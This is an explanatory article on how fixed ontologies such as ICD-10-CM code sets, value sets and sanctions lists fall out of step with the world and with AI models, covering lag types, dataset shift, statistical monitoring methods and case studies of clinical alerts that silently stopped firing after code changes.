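# Outdated ontologies in AI systems: finding and resolving mismatches between fixed categories and the world

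## How a fixed ontology and the data an AI system sees come apart

In computing, an ontology is a written account of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate. Broadly, the term includes the disease codes on hospital bills, drug catalogues, sanctions lists, and a social media platform's categories of forbidden content. Many AI systems combine an ontology with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A committee or a government revises the ontology in steps, often on fixed dates, while the learned component stays the same until somebody retrains it. Diseases, companies and slang change independently of both schedules. A mismatch arises when the ontology in use no longer fits the world or the data the system receives.

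### Forms of ontology and their places in an AI system

A taxonomy places narrower kinds under broader ones, such as weavers under textile workers and textile workers under manual workers. A code set gives each kind an official code and a definition. In ICD-10-CM, the US edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the code Z68.1 long stood for an adult body mass index (BMI) of 19.9 or less. A value set is a selection of codes that a rule treats as one concept. For example, an alert about beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, might use a value set containing the codes of every product in that class. An official list names particular parties, as a sanctions list names the people and companies that banks must not deal with. A knowledge graph stores facts as named things joined by named relations. *How Does Knowledge Evolve in Open Knowledge Graphs?* (Polleres, Pernisch and colleagues,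 2023) uses Picasso's *Guernica* as an example: the painting and the Museo Reina Sofía in Madrid are nodes, and a relation between them records where the painting hangs.

Ontologies enter an AI system at several points. For example, a model that suggests codes for hospital discharge summaries may take the codes from a patient's earlier visits as input and learn from the codes that human coders gave to old summaries. A rule on its outputs blocks any suggestion missing from the installed code set. In systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, such constraints can shape the answer itself. Testers then score the model against the codes of a particular edition. If the inputs, training labels, output rule and test all use the same old edition, the model scores well and nobody sees the mismatch.

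### Source lag, copy lag and model lag

Source lag is the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the official ontology. Copy lag is the delay before a system's copy reflects the official ontology, and model lag is the delay before the learned component reflects the ontology now in force. A standards body can shorten source lag, the system's operator can shorten copy lag, and whoever trains the model can shorten model lag.

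Database researchers distinguish valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when somebody records it. The gap between them measures source lag. Rembrandt painted *Portrait of a Young Woman* in 1632, but Wikidata, an open knowledge graph that volunteers edit, gained an entry for it only in February 2020, after experts had confirmed that the work was his. Polleres and colleagues point out that until then, anyone who counted Rembrandts in the graph got an outdated count.

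Procedure alone accounts for a good part of the lag in updating US diagnosis codes. According to the timetable in CDC's *September 2025 Topic Packet* (2025), the agenda of the committee that maintains the codes, a request filed by 5 June 2026 could lead to a code in April or October 2027, ten to sixteen months after the deadline. For requests filed by 5 December 2025, the same two dates meant a wait of sixteen to twenty-two months. A drug supply can change faster. In May 2024 Philadelphia's health department warned that medetomidine, a veterinary sedative, had entered the city's illicit fentanyl, and in December it warned of severe withdrawal among users. By the end of that year, over 70 per cent of the city's illicit fentanyl contained the drug. The proposal for a medetomidine withdrawal code reached the committee in September 2025.

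Authorities can shorten the lag when they choose to. The CDC moved the start date of the COVID-19 code, U07.1, from October to April 2020 and called this departure from the regular cycle unprecedented (*New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus*, 2020).

Copy lag is often shorter and has more mundane causes. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare insurance programme, makes new codes effective from 1 October 2026 but sets 5 October as the date for implementing them. CMS usually releases the file of codes about six weeks ahead, but the installation instructions come in a separate, later notice, which CMS acknowledges delays installation. The agency also told its contractors to review every local check that contains diagnosis codes, since updating the central file doesn't change codes typed directly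 into local rules. A copy can also be updated too early. The new codes apply to patients discharged on or after 1 October, so software that switched to them when the file arrived in August would check claims for September discharges against the wrong codes.

Model lag is easiest to see in language models, which generate a code piece by piece instead of choosing it from a list. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all of which have newer successors. The models were given hospital discharge summaries and asked for codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. Between 3.6 and 4.7 per cent of the distinct codes they gave were real but inactive in the US edition of March 2025, which was current at the time of the experiments. The share fell below 1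 per cent when a search first retrieved five candidates and the model had to pick among them, but Claude Opus 4.6 then found only 25 per cent of the correct codes, against 55 per cent without the search. The researchers work for a company with a rival coding system and used that system to relabel the test data, which favours it in the accuracy comparison. The count of inactive codes is more reliable because it depends only on the official release.

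Born and colleagues suggest that models confuse editions because codes can appear in training data without their edition marked. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a service that does not invent codes, also returned inactive ones, at a rate of about 3.5 per cent. The more likely cause there is the stored list, which may be an old copy or one that keeps retired entries. Two systems with nearly the same error rate may therefore need quite different repairs.

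A language model can be current on one code in an ontology and years behind on another, so it doesn't simply hold last year's edition intact. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on questions about earlier versions of medical guidelines was only 25 to 54 per cent of the accuracy on current ones. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has separate error classes for answers that keep superseded advice and answers that blend it with new advice. A model can also be ahead of the ontology. One trained on medical reports from 2025 may describe medetomidine withdrawal correctly even though the code set has no category for it.

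### Kinds of change that cause a mismatch

*Release Early, Release Often* (Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach, 2015) treats the meaning of a concept C as a triple (label(C), int(C), ext(C)), made up of its name, the properties that define it, and the set of things that fall under it. Any of these can change between versions, but two versions count as the same concept only if their essential properties match.

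When a category is missing, there is no triple at all, and cases are recorded under other categories. Before U07.1 took effect, AAFP, the US association of family doctors, passed on official advice to record COVID-19 under B97.29, "Other coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified elsewhere". This is a residual category, a class for whatever fits nowhere else. Cases can also scatter across several categories. In September 2025, Loeys-Dietz syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens the arteries, had no code of its own, and its records were split between Marfan syndrome and general connective tissue disorders. Guidelines recommend surgery at a lower threshold for Loeys-Dietz patients, so a model trained on those records would have learned to group people who need different care.

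A category may also split. The ICD-10-CM edition in force since 1 October 2026 has 190 new codes, 30 deletions and four revisions, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. Two of the new codes divide the old Z68.1 into Z68.18, for a BMI of 18.4 or less, and Z68.19, for 18.5 to 19.9. Reclassifying old Z68.1 records requires the measured BMI, because the old code covers both ranges. When two codes merge, old records are easier to convert because both earlier codes map to the new one, but the merger removes a distinction that a model may have relied on.

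Changes to a category's meaning are harder to notice when its name stays the same. Until October 2026, M72.2, "plantar fascial fibromatosis", covered two foot conditions: plantar fasciitis, which comes from strain on the tissue under the sole, and Ledderhose disease, which produces painful nodules there. Two podiatrists asked for separate codes, and the committee discussed the request three times between March 2024 and September 2025. Plantar fasciitis now has its own codes under M67.A. M72.2 kept its name but no longer covers plantar fasciitis, so a chart of "plantar fascial fibromatosis" cases would drop in October 2026 even if both conditions were as common as before.

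The opposite happens when a new identifier replaces an old one under the same name. One proposal in the CDC packet would delete T52.8X1, for accidental poisoning by "other organic solvents", and create T52.891 with the same wording. A human reader would hardly notice the change, but a rule that looks for T52.8X1 would stop firing.

With official lists, a mismatch can also arise from a change of status. When a government adds a company to a sanctions list or removes it, the correct treatment of payments involving the company reverses, even though its name, owners and business have not changed. An incomplete copy of the list causes a mismatch even when the official list stays the same. Starling Bank, a British online bank, for example, screened customers against only part of the sanctions list. Test sets can also be incomplete. The original SNOMED CT benchmark that Born and colleagues revised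 covered just three branches of the vocabulary, so a model's errors in the other branches could not affect its score.

### Ontologies that describe and ontologies that create facts

Disease classes describe conditions that exist independently of the classes. People had Loeys-Dietz syndrome before anyone proposed a code for it, and a class that lumps them with Marfan patients can misdescribe their condition. Sanctions, by contrast, are created by a legal act called designation, so a bank cannot have missed a sanction against someone before that person was designated.

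For legal status, source lag is zero by construction if the official list takes effect together with the act, but copy lag and model lag remain. Critics may argue that a government should have listed somebody earlier, or not at all, but that disputes the decision rather than the accuracy of the list. The list's supporting details, such as birth dates, spellings and passport numbers, can be wrong because they describe facts about whoever is listed.

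Many ontologies both describe the world and set categories by decree or convention. ICD-10-CM describes illness, but whether a claim may use M67.A01, the new code for plantar fasciitis of the right foot, depends on an official decision and the date it takes effect. The BMI boundary of 18.5, which the World Health Organization and CDC both use for "underweight", is a convention applied to a continuous measurement. Evidence about patients can show that a disease class is wrong, but evidence about a company's conduct can only persuade an authority to remove it from a sanctions list. A model that predicts from a company's behaviour whether it is under sanctions therefore cannot replace the list, however accurate it is on past cases.

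### Three forms of dataset shift

Machine learning has its own vocabulary for the data side of a mismatch. Let x stand for the inputs and y for the label. Their joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x) = p(y)p(x|y), and dataset shift means that this distribution differs between training and use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) define three forms by what changes and what stays fixed:

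- In covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. A hospital opens a clinic for eating disorders and sees more patients with a low BMI, but any given BMI still receives the same code.
- In label shift, or prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. In a bad winter a larger share of patients have influenza, and each case looks as it did before.
- In concept shift p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. For a patient with a BMI of 18.0, the probability of the label Z68.1 went from 1 on 30 September 2026 to 0 the next day, and that of Z68.18 from 0 to 1.

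When a code set is revised, the change appears in the data as concept shift even if the patients are the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* links concept shift to classes defined relative to a frame of reference. For medical codes, that frame is the edition of the code set.

A new disease fits the scheme less well, because the recorded labels contain no new class until a code exists for it. Until then, its cases go into the residual category, "other". They look unlike that category's earlier members, so p(x|y) for "other" changes together with p(y). Although Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, anyone who assumes pure label shift here and corrects only the proportions will get the wrong answer.

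Data can also shift when nothing is wrong with the ontology. *Learning from Ontology Streams with Semantic Concept Drift* (Lécué, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting in which the schema stays fixed while the facts under it change. One rule in the paper classes a bus road with long travel times as disrupted. The same road is clear in one snapshot and disrupted in a later one, so a model that predicts disruption needs fresh data, but the rule doesn't need to change.

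### An invented timeline

In an invented example, a new condition appears on day 0 and brings ten patients a day to a group of hospitals. The standards body issues a code for it on day 120, effective immediately. The hospitals install the code on day 150, and on day 240 engineers retrain the model that suggests codes. The source lag is 120 days and the copy lag is 30 days. The model lag, counted from the day the code took effect, is also 120 days, and its first 30 days overlap with the copy lag.

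| Days | What is behind | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–120 | The official code set | No right code exists. Coders use "other", official counts of the condition stay at zero, and a test marks the model correct for suggesting "other". |
| 120–150 | The installed copy and the model | A right code exists, but the hospitals' software rejects it, even on records that arrive from elsewhere. Coders go on using "other". |
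| 150–240 | The model | Coders enter the new code by hand. The model never suggests it, and its measured accuracy drops on day 150 although the model itself is the same. |

Retraining on day 240 does not fix the problem by itself. The hospitals now hold 2,400 records of the condition, 1,500 under "other" and 900 under the new code. Suppose the patients look alike and the engineers train on all the records as they stand. The model then estimates p(new code | x) as 900/2,400, or 0.375, and still suggests "other". The two labels become equally common among these records only on day 300. Leaving out all records from before day 150 would avoid the problem but would also discard good examples of every other disease. The alternative is to relabel the 1,500 early cases, which somebody must first find among all the other patients whom coders filed under "other".

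## Detecting a mismatch in the incoming data

Measuring accuracy won't reveal a missing category as long as the human coders also label its cases "other", as in the invented timeline. Some correct answers also arrive late. For example, nobody can score a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. The inputs are available immediately, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a hospital can chart them even when outcomes are slow or hard to measure.

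A mismatch monitor counts codes that match no category, tracks the share of records in residual categories, and measures how much the distribution of codes has changed since an earlier period. It raises an alarm when one of these figures leaves its usual range, and a person then has to find the cause.

### Unmatched codes and residual categories

The simplest check counts incoming codes that have no entry in the installed ontology. *Unmapped Concepts*, from PEDSnet, a US network that pools children's health records, describes a check of this kind with three outputs: the share of unmatched entries in each type of record, the same share over time, and the most frequent unmatched values. The list of values is often the most useful for diagnosis. If a single code from the latest edition accounts for most of a rise in unmatched entries, the installed copy is probably out of date, while hundreds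 of different garbled strings point to a fault in transmission.

The count of unmatched codes has to come before any step that discards them. OHDSI, an international network that maintains a common format for health records, warns that its standard analyses miss records without a standard code. An analyst who looks only at the results would see fewer patients and no error message.

The normal share of unmatched codes differs widely between hospitals. Lee, Kumagai and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points*, mapped 775,058 diagnosis records from five Japanese hospitals to ICD-10 and found no match for 0.47 per cent of them. The share was 1.75 per cent at one hospital and 0.03 per cent at another. With a common limit of 1 per cent, the first hospital would trigger the alarm constantly, while the second hospital's rate could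 grow thirtyfold without triggering it. OHDSI (2023) favours setting the limit just above the current failure rate, but this needs some care when counts are small, because chance alone could easily raise the second hospital's 54 unmatched records to 60.

A category can be missing even when every incoming code is valid, because coders can put the cases under a residual code. Medical code sets usually have two kinds of residual code. "Other specified" is for a condition that the doctor named but the code set lacks, and "unspecified" is for a record with too little detail. A new disease with a known name should therefore increase the number of "other specified" cases, while vaguer notes should increase the number of "unspecified" ones. Coders don't always apply the distinction correctly, so it makes sense to chart both.

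Public health statisticians already use residual shares in this way. *Introduction of electronic death notification in Norway* describes the level of ill-defined diagnoses as a quality measure for cause-of-death statistics. Among deaths from diabetes, that level fell after doctors began filing certificates online, so the share depends on the form doctors fill in as well as on what patients die of.

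### Control limits and a worked example

A control chart plots one figure per period between two limits that mark its ordinary range. For a share, the usual limits are

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the long-run share and n is the number of records in each period. If nothing changes, about three periods in a thousand fall outside the limits by chance.

Suppose a hospital samples 2,000 records a month and "unspecified" has long made up 4 per cent of them. The chart's control limits are then 2.7 and 5.3 per cent. If the share rises to 9 per cent one month, or 180 records instead of the expected 80, the chart raises an alarm.

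Without a long history, the hospital can compare just the two samples. The two-proportion test in Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* starts by pooling them: (80 + 180)/4,000 = 0.065. It then divides the difference by the standard error that this pooled share implies:

z = (0.09 − 0.04) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 6.4

If the underlying share had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a billion pairs of samples. That figure assumes independent records, but hospital records are often clustered. If every patient contributed five records with the same label, each sample would contain only 400 independent cases and z would drop to 2.9.

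The test does not identify the cause of a rise. A new disease could produce it, but so could new software that defaults to "unspecified", or a clinic that now sees patients before they have a firm diagnosis. *Why dementia is often not diagnosed by subtype*, a study from the United Arab Emirates, reports a real example. The share of dementia diagnoses without a subtype fell from 51 per cent in 2011 to 22 per cent in 2013, and had risen to 57 per cent by 2019. The differences between years were far larger than chance would explain, but the researchers could only suggest changes in the mix of patients, in referrals or in documentation as possible causes.

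A larger sample lets the chart detect a smaller change. Suppose the hospitals in the invented timeline record 30,000 diagnoses a month, 1,200 of them under "other", and the new condition adds 300. The share of "other" rises from 4 to about 5 per cent. A monthly sample of 2,000 would usually miss this rise, because its upper limit is 5.3 per cent. If the hospitals chart every record, the upper limit is 4.3 per cent and the alarm comes in the first month.

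Very large counts cause the opposite problem. The limits become so narrow that ordinary monthly variation crosses them, so it is better to base the limits on how much the share has varied in the past. For seasonal variation, Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the expected value and charting the difference from it. They also list cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up successive deviations. A residual share that rises by 0.2 points a month would take about seven months to cross the 5.3 per cent limit, but a CUSUM chart can react earlier.

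### Distance between two distributions of codes

The Japanese hospitals used 1,332 different codes even at the coarse three-character level. With a separate chart for each, three or four would raise a false alarm in an average month. A single distance between this month's distribution and an earlier one avoids that. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q give the share of each code i in the two periods, and mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 is the average share, then

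d(P, Q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no code in common. A code with a share of zero in one period adds nothing to that period's sum, so the formula still works when a new edition adds or deletes codes. Some researchers report the divergence, which is the expression under the root, instead of the distance, so values from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

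In the worked example, the distance is 0.087 if the extra "unspecified" records come evenly from all other codes. If they come from one code that used to hold 5 per cent and has now vanished, the distance is 0.18. The share of "unspecified" is 9 per cent in both cases, so the distance also reflects changes in the rest of the distribution. Unmatched records need their own category in this calculation, and Lee and colleagues gave them one. Otherwise, a rise in their number would not affect the distance.

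There is no universal threshold for a worrying distance, so a hospital has to calculate the distances between past periods to see what is normal. The samples should be similar in size and large relative to the number of codes, because two samples of 2,000 records spread over 1,300 codes would differ noticeably by chance.

Old records also change. Lee and colleagues extracted the diagnoses for 2022 three times, in October of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For four of the five hospitals combined, the distance between the first two extractions was only 0.0022. For the fifth, which had lost almost 3 per cent of its records, it was 0.031. Across all five, records of "other disorders of external ear" fell by a fifth between the first extraction and the last. The researchers suspect that doctors enter provisional diagnoses to justify a test and later delete them. Last month's data would then still contain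 provisional entries of the kind already deleted from last year's. For a fair comparison, the hospital must keep snapshots taken equally long after the periods they cover.

### The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in MIMIC-IV

A table of pairwise distances becomes hard to read when it covers many periods. *EHRtemporalVariability* (Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues, 2020) presents software that turns the table into a map called an information-geometric temporal projection. The software plots each period as a point, placing the points so that the distances between them match those in the table as closely as two or three dimensions allow. A gradual trend appears as a path, a seasonal pattern as a loop, and an abrupt change as a gap between clusters.

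*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) applied such projections to MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The data span October 2015, when US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers divided 239,246 adult admissions from 2008 to 2019 into twelve yearly batches. In 6,970 of these admissions, the patient died in hospital. The 61 features included age, gender, ethnic group, diagnoses and procedures.

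Raw codes from the two editions would have differed almost completely, so the researchers first grouped them into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The years still formed two clusters on the projection, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. In the later years, the circulatory and endocrine chapters made up a smaller share of the codes, and the chapter for symptoms and findings "not elsewhere classified" made up a larger one. The death rate was stable throughout, which rules out label shift.

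The researchers then compared this map with the behaviour of predictive models. For each year, they trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which both combine many decision trees, to predict death in hospital. They tested every model on every year. Most performance measures were best when the training and test years were on the same side of the code change. The researchers then clustered the years again by model performance and checked whether the two sets of clusters agreed. Fisher's exact test gave P below 0.05 in 23 of 24 comparisons.

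The dates are the main weakness. To protect patients, MIMIC-IV places admissions only within three-year groups, and the assigned year may be off by one. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have sharpened the break and exaggerated the gap between the clusters. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups. *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology* also uses those groups for MIMIC-IV, which avoids guessing the year but leaves only four points in time.

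Twelve yearly batches is also a small sample, and the exact test treats them as independent although neighbouring years resemble each other. If the patients and the models' performance had both drifted steadily for unrelated reasons, each would still have split into early and late years, and the test could have given the same result. The location of the break and the chapters that shifted are better evidence than the P values that the code change played a role. Part of the remaining shift may also come from the grouping, since the procedure chapters of the two editions do not correspond closely.

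The study shows that the shift was visible in the inputs without any model. Although the title includes the words "early indicator", the researchers drew the map using all twelve years of data, so the study does not measure how soon a hospital checking month by month would have noticed the shift.

### Telling a coding change from a change in the patients

*Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time* (Rockenschaub, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear case in English hospital data. I21, the ICD-10 code for an acute heart attack, rose from 8.0 per cent of the cardiovascular codes in the study in March 2012 to 10.9 per cent in April, and stayed at about that level. In the same month I22, the code for a subsequent heart attack, fell from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent. The patients' age, sex and level of deprivation hardly changed. The health service's financial year begins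 in April, and the timing fitted an update to the national coding standards. A real surge in heart attacks is unlikely to begin with the financial year and then stay level.

Stable age and sex are fairly weak evidence, though, because more heart attacks among the same sort of people would leave both unchanged. It is better to compare the codes with a measurement of the disease that doesn't depend on them. Heart attacks release troponin, a protein that laboratories measure in blood. If attacks had risen by a third, the number of positive troponin tests should have risen too. Such measurements can also shift when the disease hasn't changed, so two independent measurements are safer than one. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found shifts that came from changes in laboratory assays.

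Related codes that move in opposite directions on the same date also suggest a change in coding. Heslin, Owens and colleagues, in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays*, followed hospital stays across October 2015. Stays with any opioid diagnosis rose by 14.1 per cent, according to JustCoding's *Study says number of reported opioid-related diagnoses increased after ICD-10-CM implementation*. According to the breakdown in ACDIS's *Number of reported opioid-related diagnoses increased after ICD-10-CM implementation*, stays for adverse effects of prescribed opioids rose by 63.2 per cent, while those for abuse fell by 21.1 per cent and those for poisoning by 12.4 per cent. An analyst who saw only the total could have mistaken the rise for a sudden worsening of the opioid crisis.

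Release dates of code updates can help explain a break in the data, but a break that coincides with an update may have another cause. Sáez and colleagues found an abrupt fall in vague codes, such as "general symptoms", in a Boston children's hospital's records from October 1998. The annual code update took effect that month, but none of the documented changes explained the fall, and the cause is still unknown. Since the US code set changes every October, any October break will coincide with an update. A calendar of possible causes should also include changes to coding guidance, software and forms. In the Spanish region of Valencia, the recorded causes of death shifted in 2009 after new fields were added to the national death certificate. The set of contributors can also change. In the English general practice database that Rockenschaub and colleagues studied, the number of active practices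 fell from more than 343 to 165 within five years.

The most direct check is to recode a sample by hand. Coders receive the original notes from before and after the break, without the dates, and code each record under both the old and the new edition. Suppose the hospital from the worked example does this with 500 records from each period, which originally had 20 and 45 "unspecified" diagnoses. The new counts could follow one of three invented patterns:

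| Likely cause | Old edition: earlier, later records | New edition: earlier, later records |
|---|---|---|
| New edition | 20, 21 | 44, 46 |
| Different patients or vaguer notes | 20, 45 | 21, 46 |
| Different habits among the original coders | 20, 21 | 20, 21 |

Recoding is slow, and it can't identify a disease that both editions lack. Cases of such a disease would get a residual code in either edition and produce the second pattern, so someone would then have to read the notes.

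### Searching the residual records for a new category

Software can narrow down which records to read. The usual approach is to turn each residual record's notes and test results into a list of numbers, group records with similar lists, and look for a compact group that was small or absent in earlier periods. A clinician then reads a sample from the group and decides whether its members share a disease, a referring clinic or just a note template. If they share a disease, the records in the group are also candidates for relabelling, such as the 1,500 early cases in the invented timeline.

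Researchers can test a method like this by hiding a category they already know. For example, they could relabel every influenza case as "other", run the search, and measure how many of the hidden cases end up in one group and how many unrelated cases that group contains. The test should also include periods with no hidden disease, because a clustering algorithm will usually return groups whether or not a new category exists.

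*AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* addresses an easier, related task. It trains models to recognise patients with "unspecified respiratory", "unspecified neurological" or "unspecified GI" (gastrointestinal) disease, and evaluates them on data from 2014 to 2022. A rise in such predictions could give early warning of an outbreak. But the labels come from existing residual codes, so accuracy on this task does not measure whether a system can distinguish a new disease from everything else in the same category.

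### Harmless alarms and silent changes

A change in the inputs can set off an alarm without making the model perform worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, distinguishes three kinds of change: those a statistical test can detect, those that affect information the model uses, and those that worsen its performance. The study also warns that nearly stable outputs do not prove safety.

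Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that at two German hospitals the match between predicted and observed risk shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury. The models still ranked patients by risk about equally well from year to year and remained as useful for clinical decisions. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, while the kidney injury labels came from clinical criteria. This fits the idea that codes drift more than measurements do, but kidney injury was also far more common, and three conditions are too few to settle the question.

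The most serious gap in input monitoring is that a code's meaning can change while the code itself stays the same. Suppose code X covers conditions A and B, each with 100 patients a month. A revision moves B to code Y and moves C, which also has 100 patients a month, from Y to X. Both codes keep their totals, so every control chart stays flat and the distance between the code distributions for the months before and after the revision is zero. No method that uses only code frequencies can detect this change. A monitor could detect it by comparing each code with other data in the record, such as the average age or test results of the patients who receive it. Reading the release notes takes less work, but it only works for official changes.

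The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change without obvious signs. Some teams chart how much weight a model gives to each input, but Feng and colleagues caution that such a chart reflects the model's existing weights. An input can appear to gain importance while it is becoming less predictive. Detecting the change itself requires data on outcomes. In a simulation where they had this data and one new patient arrived at each step, the alarm came five patients after the change.

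When a company is added to an official list, its payments may not change, so the incoming data may contain no sign that a bank's copy of the list is outdated. The bank can instead find the mismatch by comparing its copy with the official list or by running test names through its screening system.

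## Detecting clinical alerts that fail after a drug code changes

Hospitals use clinical decision support software to check patients' records against written rules and alert a doctor when a rule's conditions are met. A rule identifies a drug by its code or by a value set, so it can stop working when somebody changes a code elsewhere in the hospital's systems. The software reports no error, because it handles the failed match like any other record that doesn't meet the rule's conditions.

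### The amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can make the thyroid underactive, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly test of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe the reminder shown to doctors if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH test from the past year. The alert's rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40.

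In November 2009 amiodarone's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Patients who started later received code 7099, which the rule did not recognise. The fault had no effect until November 2010, when the first of these newer patients reached a full year on the drug. After that, the number of alerts declined as earlier patients stopped taking amiodarone and newer ones replaced them.

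Adam Wright, one of the researchers, discovered the failure by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products and picked the amiodarone alert as an example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year without a TSH test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, and the number of alerts jumped.

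To estimate the loss, the researchers fitted a linear model to the daily alert counts from before and after the faulty period, adjusting for date and weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the period, but only 23,519 appeared, a shortfall of 9,774. One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so probably fewer than 9,774 patients went without a reminder.

### Why the count fell slowly

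Suppose an alert like this one normally appears 900 times a month. Each month, 4 per cent of the patients who have taken the drug for a year stop, and the same number who have just completed their first year replace them, so the group stays the same size. From month 13, every replacement has the new code. The turnover rate is invented, chosen to give a total loss close to the one in Boston.

| Months after the code change | Alerts that month | Missing alerts that month |
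|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 | 0 |
| 13 | 864 | 36 |
| 15 | 796 | 104 |
| 18 | 704 | 196 |
| 24 | 551 | 349 |
| 39 | 299 | 601 |

Over the 39 months, 28 per cent of the alerts go missing, compared with an estimated 29 per cent in Boston. A threshold on month-to-month change would probably never be crossed, because a fall of 36 is within ordinary variation.

A control chart with fixed limits does better. If alerts are independent, the standard deviation of a monthly count is about its square root. For a count of 900 that is 30, so a lower limit three standard deviations below is 900 − 3 × 30 = 810. The count crosses it in month 15. But if each affected patient triggers four alerts a month, the standard deviation doubles, the limit drops to 720 and the alarm comes in month 18. Growth in the number of patients would delay it further. If the hospital kept recalculating the limits from recent months,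 they would fall with the count and might never trigger an alarm.

Narrower counts would reveal the fault sooner. In month 13 of the example, patients who have just completed their first year should trigger 36 alerts but trigger none. In Boston, a count of new prescriptions under code 40 would have dropped to zero in November 2009, a year before the first alert failed to appear.

### Missing alerts and false alerts

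An abrupt failure can go unnoticed too. After the amiodarone discovery, Wright and colleagues graphed all 201 active alerts in the system and saw that one for lead tests in two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had apparently added conditions for gender and smoking status to the rule by accident, without specifying any values, so the rule could never apply. The researchers estimated that 176,708 alerts failed to fire over 850 days.

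Users notice false alerts much faster than missing ones. The hospital had another alert, which recommended aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one, and relied on an external service to classify drugs. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return empty antiplatelet classes, so the alert appeared for patients who were already on aspirin. It appeared 94,343 times over 19 days instead of the expected 24,751, and users began complaining almost immediately. A missing alert gives users nothing to report, as at Starling Bank, where screening covered only part of the sanctions list.

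The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who responded, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites, while ongoing testing had revealed them at nine and reviews of performance reports at six. No respondent was totally confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

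Officers who had experienced a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show what share of hospitals has the problem. It may also understate the number of missing alerts, because most sites relied on users to report faults. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) also found that updates to code sets caused problems across different organisations and record systems.

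### A nasal spray in a smoking-cessation value set

Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert at one healthcare organisation that was meant to appear for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them quit. The alert's value set listed drugs by ingredient, without restricting how patients took them. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the value set. Smokers who used the spray for dry eyes then counted as already receiving treatment, so the alert no longer appeared for them. One of the researchers found the error by checking the value sets after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

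The value set was up to date in that it contained every varenicline product. Building value sets from ingredients avoids failures like that of the amiodarone rule, which depended on one fixed code, but allows failures like that of the smoking rule, which accepted new products without review.

The varenicline paper describes nine malfunctions of this type. At several organisations, alerts recommending a beta-blocker for heart patients didn't appear for those using timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is itself a beta-blocker. Another alert recommended blood-level checks for patients taking cyclosporine to prevent organ rejection, but it also appeared for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops and didn't need the checks.

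Value sets can also be too narrow. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Cranky comments*, describe an alert that recommended a beta-blocker to patients already taking one, carvedilol. The drug database put carvedilol in a separate class of "alpha/beta blockers", which the rule left out. The effect of an error depends on whether the codes trigger an alert or suppress it:

| Error in the rule or value set | Codes that trigger the alert | Codes that suppress the alert |
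|---|---|---|
| A code is missing | Missing alerts (amiodarone) | False alerts (carvedilol) |
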